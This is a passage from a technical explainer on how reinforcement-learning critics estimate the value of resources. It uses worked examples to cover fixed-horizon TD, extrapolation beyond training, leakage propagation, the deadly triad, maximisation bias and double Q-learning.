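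De Asis, Chan and colleagues (2019), in *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning*, keep the clock out of the state and learn a separate value function for each number of remaining steps. Write Vʰ(s) for the reward the agent can expect over the next h steps. The target for this estimate is

r + γVʰ⁻¹(s′), with V⁰ = 0

For the tool at γ = 1, V¹ settles at 1, V² then settles at 1 + 1 = 2, and so on up to V²⁵ = 25. Every step the agent takes can update all 25 functions, whereas a table with a clock in the state updates only the entry for the current time. When the agent decides whether to buy something, it still needs to know how much time is left so it can choose the right function.

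Each function bootstraps only from the one below it, and V⁰ is known exactly, so an error in an estimate cannot feed back into that estimate. De Asis and colleagues prove that the method converges under conditions in which ordinary TD learning with function approximation can diverge. It also works with γ = 1 in tasks that never end. The differences between neighbouring values show when a reward will arrive. If V⁷ is 10 and V⁶ is 0, the agent can expect a reward of 10 on the seventh step from now.

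Computation grows with the horizon, since a horizon of 25 requires 25 value functions, each updated at every step. With n-step returns the agent can skip most of these functions, and n = 5 reduces the work to nine operations. This works when the agent is estimating the value of a fixed policy. An agent that is also improving its policy needs the skipped functions, because the best action with seven steps left may differ from the best action with six. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) still uses the method and calls it state of the art for predicting rewards over a fixed number of steps.

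### Running past the training length

Suppose an agent trained in 25-step episodes now runs for 200 steps, as in the Monster Gridworld experiments discussed in a later section. At γ = 1, the tool is worth 200 at the start. The TD(0) estimate of 25 was too high on almost every step of training, but it is now too low for the first 175 steps and too high only for the last 24. A tool that costs 30 would never have been worth buying in training. It would now be worth buying for most of the run, but an agent that relies on its old estimate would not buy it.

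Giving the agent a clock doesn't solve this, because a table has no entries for 26 or more steps left, and training never corrected a neural network's outputs for those times. Fixed-horizon values are easier to extend, because V²⁶ can bootstrap from V²⁵, but the agent would need 175 more functions to cover the whole run. The critic that bootstrapped at each cut-off needs no change if the task does continue past that point, because its estimate of 100 never depended on the 25-step limit.

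Policies can fail in longer runs for the same reason. The one-legged robot's dive at step 300 earns the most distance in the time allowed but leaves it on the ground if the simulation continues. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found a milder form of this failure in language-model agents that operate websites. Agents trained with a limit of 5 steps learned quickly but got worse with further training, and they often stopped too early in tests that allowed many more steps. Longer limits made learning slower and noisier, but they helped on a complex site that required exploration. They made little difference on a simpler site, so the paper's method raises the limit during training.

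*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) measured a sharper drop. A small language model that had learned four-step workflows perfectly completed 5 of 20 eight-step workflows and none of 20 sixteen-step ones. Models of the same size that trained on the longer workflows completed 20 and 17, respectively. The models learned by imitating correct examples, without a critic. Wrong value estimates therefore can't have caused the drop, so agents evidently have other difficulties with longer runs too.

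*IterResearch* (2025) claims that its research agents can run far longer than they did in training because their state has the same form at round 10 as at round 1,000. The paper adds the condition that the states themselves must remain similar to those in training. Resources that accumulate can easily break this condition. An agent that gains one coin per step never holds more than 25 in training, but after 200 steps it may hold 200, and its critic was not trained on the value of the extra coins.

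## What happens when a neural network or other shared formula estimates the value of resources?

A table would need about 102 million entries to cover 1,000 positions, 100 possible sums of money and ten tools that the agent may or may not hold, and experience with $50 would teach the agent nothing about $51. A formula or neural network that uses the same parameters for every state uses that experience to estimate the value of having $51, but also of having $500, where it may not apply.

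### One update, many amounts

The simplest shared formula has one parameter, or weight, w, and values m keys at

V = w × m

After each step, the weight w changes by the learning rate times the error times m. Suppose w starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.05, and an agent with 3 keys then collects a return of 3. The error is 3, so w rises to 0.05 × 3 × 3 = 0.45, and the estimate for 3 keys rises to 1.35. The same update also raises the estimate for 1 key to 0.45 and the estimate for 10 keys to 4.5. The increase for 10 keys is more than three times the increase for the 3 keys the agent actually held.

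Now suppose a training task has 3 keys and 10 chests. As before, each chest pays 1 and uses up one key, and there is no discount. The agent passes through states with 3 keys and 10 chests, 2 keys and 9 chests, and 1 key and 8 chests, and their values are 3, 2 and 1. A linear critic adds up a weight for each key and a weight for each chest. The only weights that fit all three states are 1 per key and 0 per chest.

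The true value in any state is the smaller of the two numbers, because an agent needs both a key and a chest to earn anything.

| Keys | Chests | True value | Critic's estimate | True worth of one more key | Critic's worth of one more key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is generalisation at its best, since the critic is right about 8 keys without ever having seen more than 3. In the third row it predicts 10 where the truth is 3, and it still adds 1 for each useless key. In the last row the agent has opened every chest, and the critic values the seven leftover keys at 7. (A later section describes how agents trained on a task of this kind actually behave.)

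Even with more varied training, a linear critic can misjudge the value of an extra key. Suppose it has to fit two starting states, one with 3 keys and 10 chests and one with 10 keys and 3 chests, and both states are worth 3. Weights of 3/13, or about 0.23, on both keys and chests fit both values exactly. The critic then estimates that one more key is worth about 0.23 in either state, but its true worth is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

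A neural network can represent the right answer. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A single such unit is enough here, because the smaller of the two numbers equals

keys − ReLU(keys − chests)

In the original training task, however, there are always seven more chests than keys. The unit's input is always −7 and its output always 0, so training errors never change the weight on it. Although the network is able to learn that surplus keys are useless, it doesn't learn this from the original task.

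*Interference* is the effect of an update in one state on the estimate in another. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it by how closely the parameter changes for the two states align. For the one-weight critic it is the product of the two amounts, which is why the update at 3 keys changed the estimate at 10 so much. Too much interference can make learning unstable, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) explains. But Bengio and colleagues found that networks trained by TD tend to generalise too little, while networks trained on fixed targets seemed to show the reverse, and the paper suggests bootstrapping as the cause. A real critic may therefore fail to generalise from 3 keys to 8, where it should, and also generalise to states where it shouldn't.

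### Sharp jumps in value

Being at a locked door is worth 10 to an agent with the only key that opens it and 0 to an agent without it. If the network's input is a camera image, these two states may differ by only a few pixels in a corner. The network will then probably estimate values between 0 and 10 for both, such as 9 with the key and 1 without.

Monte Carlo targets leave such an error mostly where it arose, but bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the network can easily distinguish having the key from not having it at a state 50 steps before the door. The correct values there are 6.05 with the key and 0 without it, but TD(0) gives 5.45 and 0.61. The learned marginal worth of the key is therefore 4.84 instead of 6.05. This is a fifth too low, and the same proportional error occurs at every other distance. This kind of smoothing pulls the two estimates towards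 each other, so it understates the key's importance.

In *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (2018), Penedones, Vincent and colleagues named this effect *leakage propagation* and demonstrated it in simulated mazes. An agent moves at random through a flat area with walls and one or more circular zones that give a reward of 30. The network receives only the agent's coordinates, so its inputs are almost identical for two points on opposite sides of a thin wall, even if the route between them is very long. The researchers trained one network with Monte Carlo targets and one with TD targets on the same 100 trajectories, with γ = 0.99. They compared both networks' estimates with near-exact values, obtained by simulating 1,000 trajectories from each point of a grid.

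In one maze, a wall completely separates two rooms, and only the lower room contains a reward, so every point in the upper room is worth 0. The Monte Carlo network overestimated values in a narrow strip along the wall. The TD network overestimated values in much of the upper room and seemed to underestimate them in the lower one.

They also worked out how far the error spreads in a simple case. States 0, 1, 2 and so on form a line, there are no rewards, and the correct value is 0 everywhere, but the critic is stuck with an error of 1 at state 0. The agent steps away from state 0 with probability p and towards it with probability q = 1 − p, where p is below one half. TD(0) then settles on an error of rˢ at state s, with

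r = [1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)] / (2pγ)

With p = 0.4, the error ten steps from the source is 0.05 at γ = 0.9, 0.64 at γ = 0.99 and 0.95 at γ = 0.999. So a high discount factor, which lets a critic value distant uses of a resource, also lets errors from further away affect its estimates.

A better description of the state reduces the problem. When Penedones and colleagues transformed the coordinates by hand so that points on opposite sides of a wall lay far apart, the TD estimates became sharp and much more accurate. Two descriptions that a network learned from the trajectories alone also helped, though less. One was learned by predicting how far apart in time two states were, and the other by predicting the agent's average future position. The second had to be learned with Monte Carlo targets, because TD would have reintroduced the leakage. For a key, the equivalent is giving the critic a separate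 input that is 1 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. That is easy in a grid world but not when the agent has to recognise from an image what it is holding. Penedones and colleagues do not claim that their learned descriptions extend to such inputs.

### How much does leakage matter in practice?

A follow-up, *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (Penedones, Riquelme and colleagues, 2019), compared TD and Monte Carlo targets across amounts of data. In most of the mazes, TD was more accurate with few episodes and Monte Carlo with many, because noise in the returns averages out with more data but leakage does not. On four Atari games, TD did well at every amount of data tested, while a single Monte Carlo network struggled in all four, so noise was evidently a larger problem than leakage in those games. The researchers suggest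 that Monte Carlo may need an extremely large number of samples to outperform TD when the input is an image.

The paper's method chooses between the TD and Monte Carlo targets in each state. Three networks trained on Monte Carlo returns provide a 95% confidence interval for each value. If the TD target falls inside the interval, the critic uses it. Otherwise, it uses the middle of the interval. In the corridor, a TD target of 1 for a state without the key would fall outside a narrow interval around 0, so the critic would use the middle of the interval instead. In the mazes, the method usually performed close to the better of TD and Monte Carlo. In the Atari games, it behaved much like plain TD, perhaps because the intervals were too wide to exclude any TD targets.

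Wissmann, Hein and colleagues (2025), in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, found that jumps can seriously disrupt learning even without bootstrapping. In a standard task where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, they first replaced bootstrapped targets with simulated returns, then used the task's real equations for the simulation so that the targets were correct. Both changes made learning much steadier. Even so, on average only 28% of the training rounds produced a policy that kept the pole up, and a policy that failed completely could follow a successful one. When they retrained networks on the same targets from 100 random starting points, performance varied widely, and neither training nor validation error predicted which networks would do well.

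A plot of the true values showed why. They jumped up and down between almost identical pole angles, even for a policy as simple as always pushing left. The network fitted an average through the jumps, so the worse action could get the higher estimate near one. Monte Carlo targets keep such errors local, but an agent that acts on the estimates can still choose the wrong action wherever a jump occurs.

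The value of money can also jump at many points. If a tool costs $100, the hundredth dollar may be worth as much as the tool, while the ninety-ninth adds almost nothing. A shop with twenty prices creates twenty such jumps. A critic whose estimates change smoothly spreads the tool's value over the dollars on either side of $100, so it would overvalue an extra dollar at $80 and undervalue the one that completes the purchase.

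Recent work still reports the same difficulty. *CACTO-BIC* (2026), a robot control method, trains a second network to predict where the critic's errors are large. Large errors tend to occur at jumps in the value function, where the policy may have the most room to improve. *One for All* (2026) reports that a fully trained model on a robot pick-and-place task had a TD error near 0 early in an episode, but that the error later rose to around 10, with values of about 100. The paper attributes the rise to jumps in the value function and says that rescaling the rewards can help.

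### How far off can TD learning end up?

For linear critics, mathematicians have put a limit on the damage. Measure a critic by its mean squared error, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it. Some choice of weights makes this error as small as the formula allows, and Monte Carlo learning approaches that choice with enough data. TD(0) settles on a different choice, for which

error of TD(0) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × smallest possible error

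At γ = 0.99 the factor is 100. The result holds for a fixed policy in a task that never ends, with a discount factor below 1 and a critic that is linear in its weights. The learning rate must shrink suitably over time, no input may duplicate the others, and the critic must update each state as often as the policy visits it. A closely related bound covers tasks with episodes. Neither result applies to neural networks in general, and Bista lists as a pitfall the assumption that convergence results for tables carry over to them.

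The factor of 100 is a loose upper bound. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) give a sharper one in a footnote, as Penedones and colleagues point out. It limits the squared error to 1/(1 − γ²) times the best achievable squared error. At γ = 0.99 that factor is about 50, so the typical error is at most about seven times the best achievable. In *Optimal oracle inequalities for solving projected fixed-point equations*, Mou, Pananjady and Wainwright (2020) prove that no method that learns from limited samples can improve on this sharper factor in the worst case. They also show that a much smaller factor is achievable in many particular problems.

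The tool in the 25-step episode poses one of the milder problems. A critic whose input doesn't include the time step gives all 25 steps the same value, so it is a linear critic with one weight. At γ = 0.99, the Monte Carlo estimate of 12.0 has a mean squared error of about 41, while the TD(0) estimate of 20.2 has an error of about 107, 2.6 times as large.

For resources, a more serious limitation than the bound's size is that it covers only states the policy visits, and concerns the values of those states rather than the differences between them. In the training task with 3 keys and 10 chests, the linear critic fits every state perfectly, so the smallest possible error is 0 and TD(0) reaches it. The same critic's estimate is off by 7 for the state with 10 keys and 3 chests, which has no weight in the average.

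### When estimates grow without limit

Without the condition on how often each state is updated, even the one-weight critic V = w × m can fail completely.

Suppose the keys open nothing, so any number of them is worth 0. The agent holds one key, picks up a second for no reward, and the episode ends a step later. Let w start at 1, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. The TD error for the pick-up is 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w, so each update on that step multiplies w by 1.098. The update raises the estimate for one key toward the estimate for two, but the critic always values two keys at twice as much as one, so the estimate for two rises by twice as much.

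On the last step, with two keys, the target is 0 and the update multiplies w by 0.6. An agent that learns from its own complete episodes applies both updates equally often, so each episode multiplies w by 1.098 × 0.6, or about 0.66. The estimate quickly shrinks toward 0, which is the correct value.

If the agent learns from stored experience that contains only the pick-up, w reaches about 107 after 50 updates and about 11,500 after 100, although no key has ever earned anything. Even if the agent also replays the ending, w still grows without limit when it replays the pick-up six times as often.

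Three things together cause this growth, and textbooks call the combination the *deadly triad*. Function approximation ties the two estimates to the same weight, bootstrapping uses one estimate to set the target for the other, and *off-policy* learning updates on a different mix of experience from the one the evaluated policy would produce. Removing any one of them stops the growth in this example. With a table instead of a shared weight, the estimate for two keys would stay at its starting value of 2 and the estimate for one key would move to 1.98, which is wrong but finite. Monte Carlo targets would multiply w by 0.9 at each pick-up and shrink it toward 0.

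Yet DQN agents combine all three and often work well, so *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tests experimentally when the triad causes problems in such agents. One possible safeguard is the *target network*, an older copy of the critic that supplies the targets and is refreshed only occasionally. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (2021) analyses theoretically how it can stabilise linear critics. In the two-key example, a copy alone would only slow the growth. The live critic's weight would settle at 1.98 times the copy's, and the next refresh would give the copy that larger weight, so the growth would continue.

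A less extreme version of this feedback can occur when the agent chooses between actions. DQN-style critics usually have a separate output for each action. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes how a reward for one action therefore raises the estimate for that action in similar states, but not the estimates for other actions. The same action then tends to have the highest estimate in the next state, and Q-learning uses that inflated estimate to update the first one, raising it further. If picking up a third coin once led to a reward, picking up a fourth will also look better, which makes picking up the third look better still.

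### How researchers train value networks now

Much recent work on critics tries to keep this kind of feedback under control. The most consistent result is that *normalisation* helps, which means rescaling the signals inside a network so that they don't become too large or too small. *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained robots to make corrections to an existing controller. Without normalisation, the critic failed almost entirely at inserting a peg into a hole and did much worse at pushing a chair. Two kinds of normalisation worked well, with little difference between them.

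*FlashSAC* (2026), a method for robots with many joints, normalises the signals before each nonlinear step and limits the size of the network's weights, because growing weights amplify errors under bootstrapping. Its critic assigns probabilities to evenly spaced possible returns between a fixed minimum and maximum, rather than outputting a single number. The method rescales rewards so that returns stay within that range.

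Larger networks don't automatically make better critics. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) enlarged the critics for a simulated dog and a simulated humanoid learning to run. Neither a better architecture nor a better training regime was enough alone. Large critics gave the most stable results when an advanced architecture was combined with dynamic sparse training, in which the network uses only some of its possible connections and changes which ones as it learns.

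Critics for language models have a related problem of scale. In *EasyPPO* (2026), prompts with more variable returns influenced the critic's updates more, so the method divides the error for each prompt by the noise in its returns. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, gives the critic its own full-size network and trains it before the actor's first update.

These measures make critics more stable and more accurate on the states they are trained on, but they don't supply information about resource amounts that never occurred in training. A stable network trained only on 3 keys and 10 chests can still assign a value of 1 to every surplus key.

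### Amounts that the data never contained

Suppose stored data covers agents with up to $15. Each dollar buys an item worth a reward of 1, but the shop has only 20 items, so the correct value of $100 is 20. A critic's estimate for $100 depends mostly on its form. A linear critic estimates 100, and a ReLU network may give a similar estimate because it continues in a straight line far enough from its data. A network built from units that level off will also level off, at a value the data doesn't determine. A method that copies the nearest known case estimates 15, which is close to the correct value only because the shop runs out soon after $15.

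An agent that can still act will eventually correct such an estimate by getting the money and trying to spend it. An agent that learns only from stored data can't, and bootstrapping can carry the error into states that the data covers well. Suppose an agent with $15 could ask for a loan of $85, which no agent in the data ever tried. The lender always refuses, so asking only wastes a step. If the critic values asking as though the loan will succeed, and values $100 at 100, its estimate for asking is 0.99 × 100 = 99, compared with 15 for going shopping. Q-learning uses the larger value, so the state one step earlier gets a target of about 98 instead of 14.85. More of the same data would not help, because none of it contains a request for a loan.

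SARSA would avoid this error because it uses only the next actions recorded in the data, but it would also miss a loan that really was available. Lowering the estimates for unfamiliar actions can also help, but it can make useful resources look worthless, as a later section explains. A critic with a fixed range of returns, like the one in *FlashSAC*, limits the size of the error. If its range ended at 20, the loan's estimated value could never exceed 20.

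Approximators that only average the targets they have seen, such as nearest-neighbour methods, can't produce a value outside the range of those targets. This also guarantees that they won't diverge when bootstrapping with a discount. Neural networks and linear formulas lack that guarantee, but after seeing only 3 keys they can correctly estimate the value of 8, whereas an averaging method would still give the value of 3.

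### Building in diminishing returns

Designers often know something about the shape of the value function before training starts. For example, the tenth truck at a depot usually helps less than the first. Operations researchers, who plan the use of vehicles, stock and energy, frequently build this into the critic by making value a *concave* function of the amount of a resource, meaning each further unit adds no more value than the one before.

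A common version stores one slope for each unit, so that the value of m units is the sum of the first m slopes. Suppose the current slopes for five keys are 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and new experience raises the third to 0.9. The third key would now be worth more than the second, which breaks the rule that each unit is worth no more than the one before. The algorithm replaces both slopes with their average, giving 1, 0.85, 0.85, 0.2 and 0, and the estimate for three keys rises from 2.3 to 2.7. The critic here estimates marginal worth directly, whereas with the networks above it has to be calculated as the difference between two values.

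This form makes allocation easy. Suppose a firm has three trucks for two depots. Successive trucks are worth 9, 4 and 1 at the first depot and 7, 6 and 2 at the second. Sending each truck where it adds the most value puts one at the first depot and two at the second, for a total of 22. A linear critic fitted to the totals for three trucks would value each truck at 4.67 at the first depot and 5 at the second, so all three would go to the second, for a total of 15. The simple version, with a separate curve for each depot, ignores that a truck at one depot could help at the other.

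Concavity also lets the critic learn more from each observation. If it observes just once that a fourth key adds nothing when there are 3 chests, concavity implies that later keys add nothing either, so the estimate for 10 keys and 3 chests falls to 3. Without that observation, concavity doesn't help, because a critic that values every key at 1 produces a straight line, which is also concave. Designers can impose concavity on a neural network by restricting the signs of some of its weights and choosing suitable units.

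Restricting the critic to concave functions does harm when an extra unit of a resource is worth more than the one before it. For the door with two locks, the slopes are 0 for the first key and 10 for the second. A concave critic can't represent rising slopes, so the averaging step turns them into 5 and 5. An agent that relied on this critic would pay 3 for a single key even if no second key existed.

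## Why are resources sometimes valued too highly?

A critic can overvalue a resource because its input omits the time left, or because it extrapolates to amounts that never occurred in training. Q-learning can also overvalue one when every estimate is correct on average, because it bases its targets on the largest of several estimates, and the largest tends to be one with a positive error.

### The largest of several noisy estimates

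Suppose a coin buys one of two items, and either item gives a reward of 10. The critic's estimate for each item is independently equally likely to be 9 or 11. The larger estimate is 9 only when both are 9, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 11, so it averages 10.5. Q-learning uses this larger estimate as the value of holding the coin, so it overvalues the coin by 0.5 on average. Researchers call this *maximisation bias*.

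The bias usually grows with the number of options. If all uses of a resource are equally good and each estimate has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the expected excess is as follows.

| Equally good uses | Expected excess |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

With σ = 1, a coin that buys any one of ten items worth 10 appears to be worth 11.54 on average, while a key that opens a single chest worth 10 appears to be worth 10. If each cost 11, the agent would typically buy the coin, losing 1, and refuse the key. This suggests that Q-learning overvalues versatile resources such as money more than specialised ones. This is an inference from the general result about actions, and none of the studies in this section tested it on resources.

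The excess shrinks when one use is clearly the best. If the coin buys an item worth 10 or an item worth 9, and σ = 1, the larger estimate averages 10.20, which is 0.20 above the best-policy value. But the noise also makes the agent choose the worse item 24% of the time, so it gets 9.76 on average, and the estimate is 0.44 above this present-policy value. If the second item is worth only 7, both gaps are below 0.1.

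Correlated errors also reduce the bias. A critic that overestimates all ten items by the same amount overvalues the coin, but taking the maximum doesn't add to the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the expected excess for ten items halves to 0.77σ. A neural network computes its estimates from shared internal signals, so its errors are probably somewhat correlated.

The coin's marginal worth also depends on what the agent can do without it. If the agent has only one option without the coin, worth 4, the coin adds 6, but with σ = 1 the critic's estimates with and without the coin differ by 11.54 − 4 = 7.54. If the agent instead has ten options without the coin, each worth 4, the critic overestimates both states by 1.54, so the difference between them is correct. The coin is overvalued only to the extent that it adds equally good choices.

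### How a small excess grows

Bootstrapping passes the excess back to earlier states, where taking the maximum can add more. If the maximum adds an average excess of b in each state, the errors build up like the constant errors in the section on the discount factor. Far from the reward, the total approaches

γb + γ²b + γ³b + … = γb/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and b = 0.1, the limit of the accumulated error is 9.9. For a key 50 steps before a door that gives a reward of 10, the correct value is 6.05 and the accumulated error is 3.91, so the critic's estimate is 9.96. The error almost exactly cancels the discount for the delay. With b = 0.2, the estimate is 13.9, more than the agent can ever receive from the door.

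Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, first identified this problem. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, and showed that with n equally good actions each update is too high by

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. They also worked out when the error would defeat learning. For a reward of 1 and a repeated excess of c, they expect Q-learning to fail if γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), because the estimates then rise with distance from the goal. An excess of 0.2 on a reward of 10 corresponds to c = 0.02, which gives a threshold of 0.980. This is the same threshold as for money that grows by 2% a step. In both cases, waiting appears to add more than discounting takes away, but here the growth isn't real.

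Lowering the discount factor γ doesn't always help, because it also shrinks the differences in value between distant states. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions and a path of 60 steps, no discount factor would work if ε exceeded about 0.0094, less than 1% of the reward. Their calculation assumes the worst case, in which all later estimates are correct and the excess at the start is as large as possible.

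They then trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle. The robot had five actions and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. With their best-performing approximator, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. In one of the less successful versions, estimates were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1.

Maximisation bias can raise or lower a resource's estimated marginal worth, because it can inflate the values of states without the resource as well as states with it. In the corridor without the key, every action may be equally useless, and the bias is largest when all actions are equally good. If b is 0.2 there too, the estimate could climb towards 19.8 while the correct value is 0, and the critic would then value having no key above having one.

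### Double Q-learning

The bias arises because the agent uses the same noisy estimates to choose the best action and to value it. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) separates these two steps. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and uses each experience to update only one of them, chosen at random. To update A, it picks the best next action using A but takes that action's value from B. To update B, it swaps their roles.

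For the coin with two equally good items, the item with the higher estimate in A may well be overestimated there. B's error for that item is independent, so B's estimate still averages 10. If the items are worth 10 and 9, with σ = 1 in each table, the worse item has the higher estimate in A 24% of the time, and the target averages 9.76. This equals what the agent would get on average by choosing according to A, but it is below the best-policy value of 10. Van Hasselt proves that this kind of estimate can be too low on average but never too high.

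One of his experiments was roulette, with 170 possible bets and an option to walk away for $0. Nearly every $1 bet loses 5.3 cents on average. The discount factor was 0.95. After 100,000 rounds in which Q-learning updated every action, it valued each bet at $22.63 to $22.67 when the learning rate fell in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of updates. When the learning rate fell more slowly, it still valued each bet at about $9.60. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

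By the end, the estimates for the 170 bets were within a few cents of one another, so they contained little noise. Most of the $22 overestimate was probably left over from early training, when the estimates varied widely, and Q-learning then corrected it very slowly because the learning rate was shrinking. Van Hasselt's experiment ignored the player's funds, so it doesn't show how Q-learning would value an extra dollar. If the state included those funds, each dollar would let the player place another overvalued bet.

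A second experiment used a small grid in which each ordinary step gave a reward of −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to the correct value of 0.36. So an agent can choose better actions without estimating value much more accurately.

### Estimates and real returns on Atari

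Random rewards are not necessary for the bias. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that it can follow from errors of any kind. Take m actions that are all worth the same, with estimates that are correct on average across the actions but have a mean squared error of C. The largest estimate must then be too high by at least

√(C/(m − 1))

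This minimum holds even if the errors aren't independent. It falls as m rises, while the typical excess in the table above grows. A resource with more uses is usually overvalued more, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* tested DQN on 49 Atari games. The paper compared DQN's average value estimates, recorded during training over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps, with the average discounted returns that the best learned policy obtained when run after training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games. In *Asterix* and *Wizard of Wor*, the overestimates were extreme, and the agent's scores fell as the estimates rose.

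Their remedy, Double DQN, selects the best next action with the current network and estimates that action's value with the target network, an older copy of the current network that DQN already keeps. This brought the estimates much closer to the real returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. The effect varied between games, and the raw score in *Centipede* fell by half. DQN had learned to play *Pong* optimally despite overestimating slightly, so a value estimate can be too high without making the actions worse.

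The target network is a poor substitute for an independent critic because it is a recent copy with many of the same errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates, each updated using the other, as in van Hasselt's original method. The two sets shared most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and improved performance in 47.

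Making the two sets more independent reduced the estimates further. With separate networks, the estimates were often too low. Giving each network its own stored experience lowered them again and substantially harmed performance. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that reducing overestimation does not necessarily improve play.

### What current methods do

In actor-critic methods for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a robot's joint, the critic can't compare every possible action. Instead, the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates, so it also favours actions whose estimates are too high. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) describes the most widely used remedy, training two critics and using the lower estimate in the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that designers accept the resulting tendency to underestimate because it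 may only slow improvement, while overestimation can push the actor towards actions whose estimated value is falsely high.

This remedy lowers the estimates for all resources but still favours the versatile ones. If two critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the lower estimate for a resource with one use is 0.56σ too low on average. For a resource with ten equally good uses, the agent takes the lower estimate for each use and then chooses the largest of the ten, which is still about 0.67σ too high on average. The difference in average error between the two resources shrinks only from 1.54σ to 1.23σ.

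Some methods use more critics. *VaDar* (2026) calls such groups the standard remedy. It uses ten critics by default and combines their estimates by a rule such as the average or the minimum. Averaging reduces the noise. With four critics whose errors are independent, it halves both σ and the expected excess at each maximum. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews averaging and many other remedies, including some that aim to correct the underestimation that double Q-learning causes.

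Other methods modify the critic's target. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) trains a critic to predict a range of possible returns, then discards the largest predictions before computing the target. Without this step, performance fell substantially. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) subtracts a penalty that grows with the target's uncertainty.

Deliberate pessimism is popular, but it may not always be needed. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (2024) cites a finding that layer normalisation can improve performance without causing overestimation. PPO trains its critic on the returns of the agent's own recent actions, so the critic's target contains no maximum. This avoids the bias that a maximum introduces, though the critic can still overvalue resources for other reasons.

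### Credit for good times

Maximisation bias depends on errors in the estimates, but Lettau and Uhlig (1999), in *Rules of Thumb versus Dynamic Programming*, describe a *good state bias* that can remain after unlimited experience. They study people who choose between rules of thumb by comparing how well each rule has done on average. A rule that applies only in good times is averaged over those times alone, while a rule that always applies is averaged over bad times too. The comparison can therefore favour the first rule even when it is the worse choice in good times.

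Their main application is explaining why people's spending responds more to temporary changes in income than standard theory predicts. An earlier version of the paper, *Rule of Thumb and Dynamic Programming* (1995), explains that a bad decision in good times can "feel better" than a good decision in bad times. People may therefore learn to overspend a windfall even when the best rule is available to them.

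In an example with invented numbers, a consumer receives 16 every second day and nothing on the days between. Spending an amount c gives a utility of √c, and the daily discount factor γ is 0.9. The "spread" rule applies every day and divides the money evenly until the next payday, so the consumer spends 8 a day for a utility of 2.83 each time. The "splurge" rule applies only on paydays and spends all 16 at once, for a utility of 4 that day and 0 the next. Over the two days, spreading gives a discounted utility of 5.37 and splurging gives 4.

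Each rule has a single strength, which moves towards the utility the rule has just produced plus γ times the strength of the rule the consumer uses next. If the consumer always spreads, the strength of "spread" settles at 2.83/(1 − 0.9) = 28.3. Splurging on one payday then has a target of 4 + 0.9 × 28.3 = 29.5, so splurging looks better. Having nothing to spend the next day lowers the strength of "spread", because it is the only rule available that day. If the consumer then splurges every payday, both strengths settle below 28.3, but "splurge" remains ahead at 21.1, compared with 18.9 for "spread".

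Howitt and Özak (2013), in *Adaptive Consumption Behavior*, describe Lettau and Uhlig's agents as updating strengths in this way, using a variant of the classifier system used by agents in the Kiyotaki–Wright economy. The update is the same as SARSA's, but with a rule in place of an action in a particular state. This matters because each rule has only one strength for all the states in which it applies. SARSA with a full table has a separate value for each action in each state, so it can distinguish waking up with 8 from waking up with nothing.

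That distinction corrects the mistake. If the consumer normally spreads, the value of the day after payday with nothing left is 0 + 0.9 × 28.3 = 25.5. Splurging once is then worth 4 + 0.9 × 25.5 = 26.9, which is less than the 28.3 from spreading. But the agent needs to know what each amount of leftover money is worth, and that depends on the best decisions on all later days. Finding those values means solving the Bellman equation for every state, which economists call solving the dynamic program. Adding a fixed handicap to rules for good times would not be enough, because the right correction depends on what each rule leaves behind.

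Ordinary TD learning can approximate these values from experience, so good state bias is mainly a risk when the critic treats different states alike. For example, a critic that cannot tell how much money the agent has may credit a purchase with rewards that the agent could get only because it was already rich. Lettau and Uhlig studied lists of rules, so extending good state bias to neural critics is an inference.

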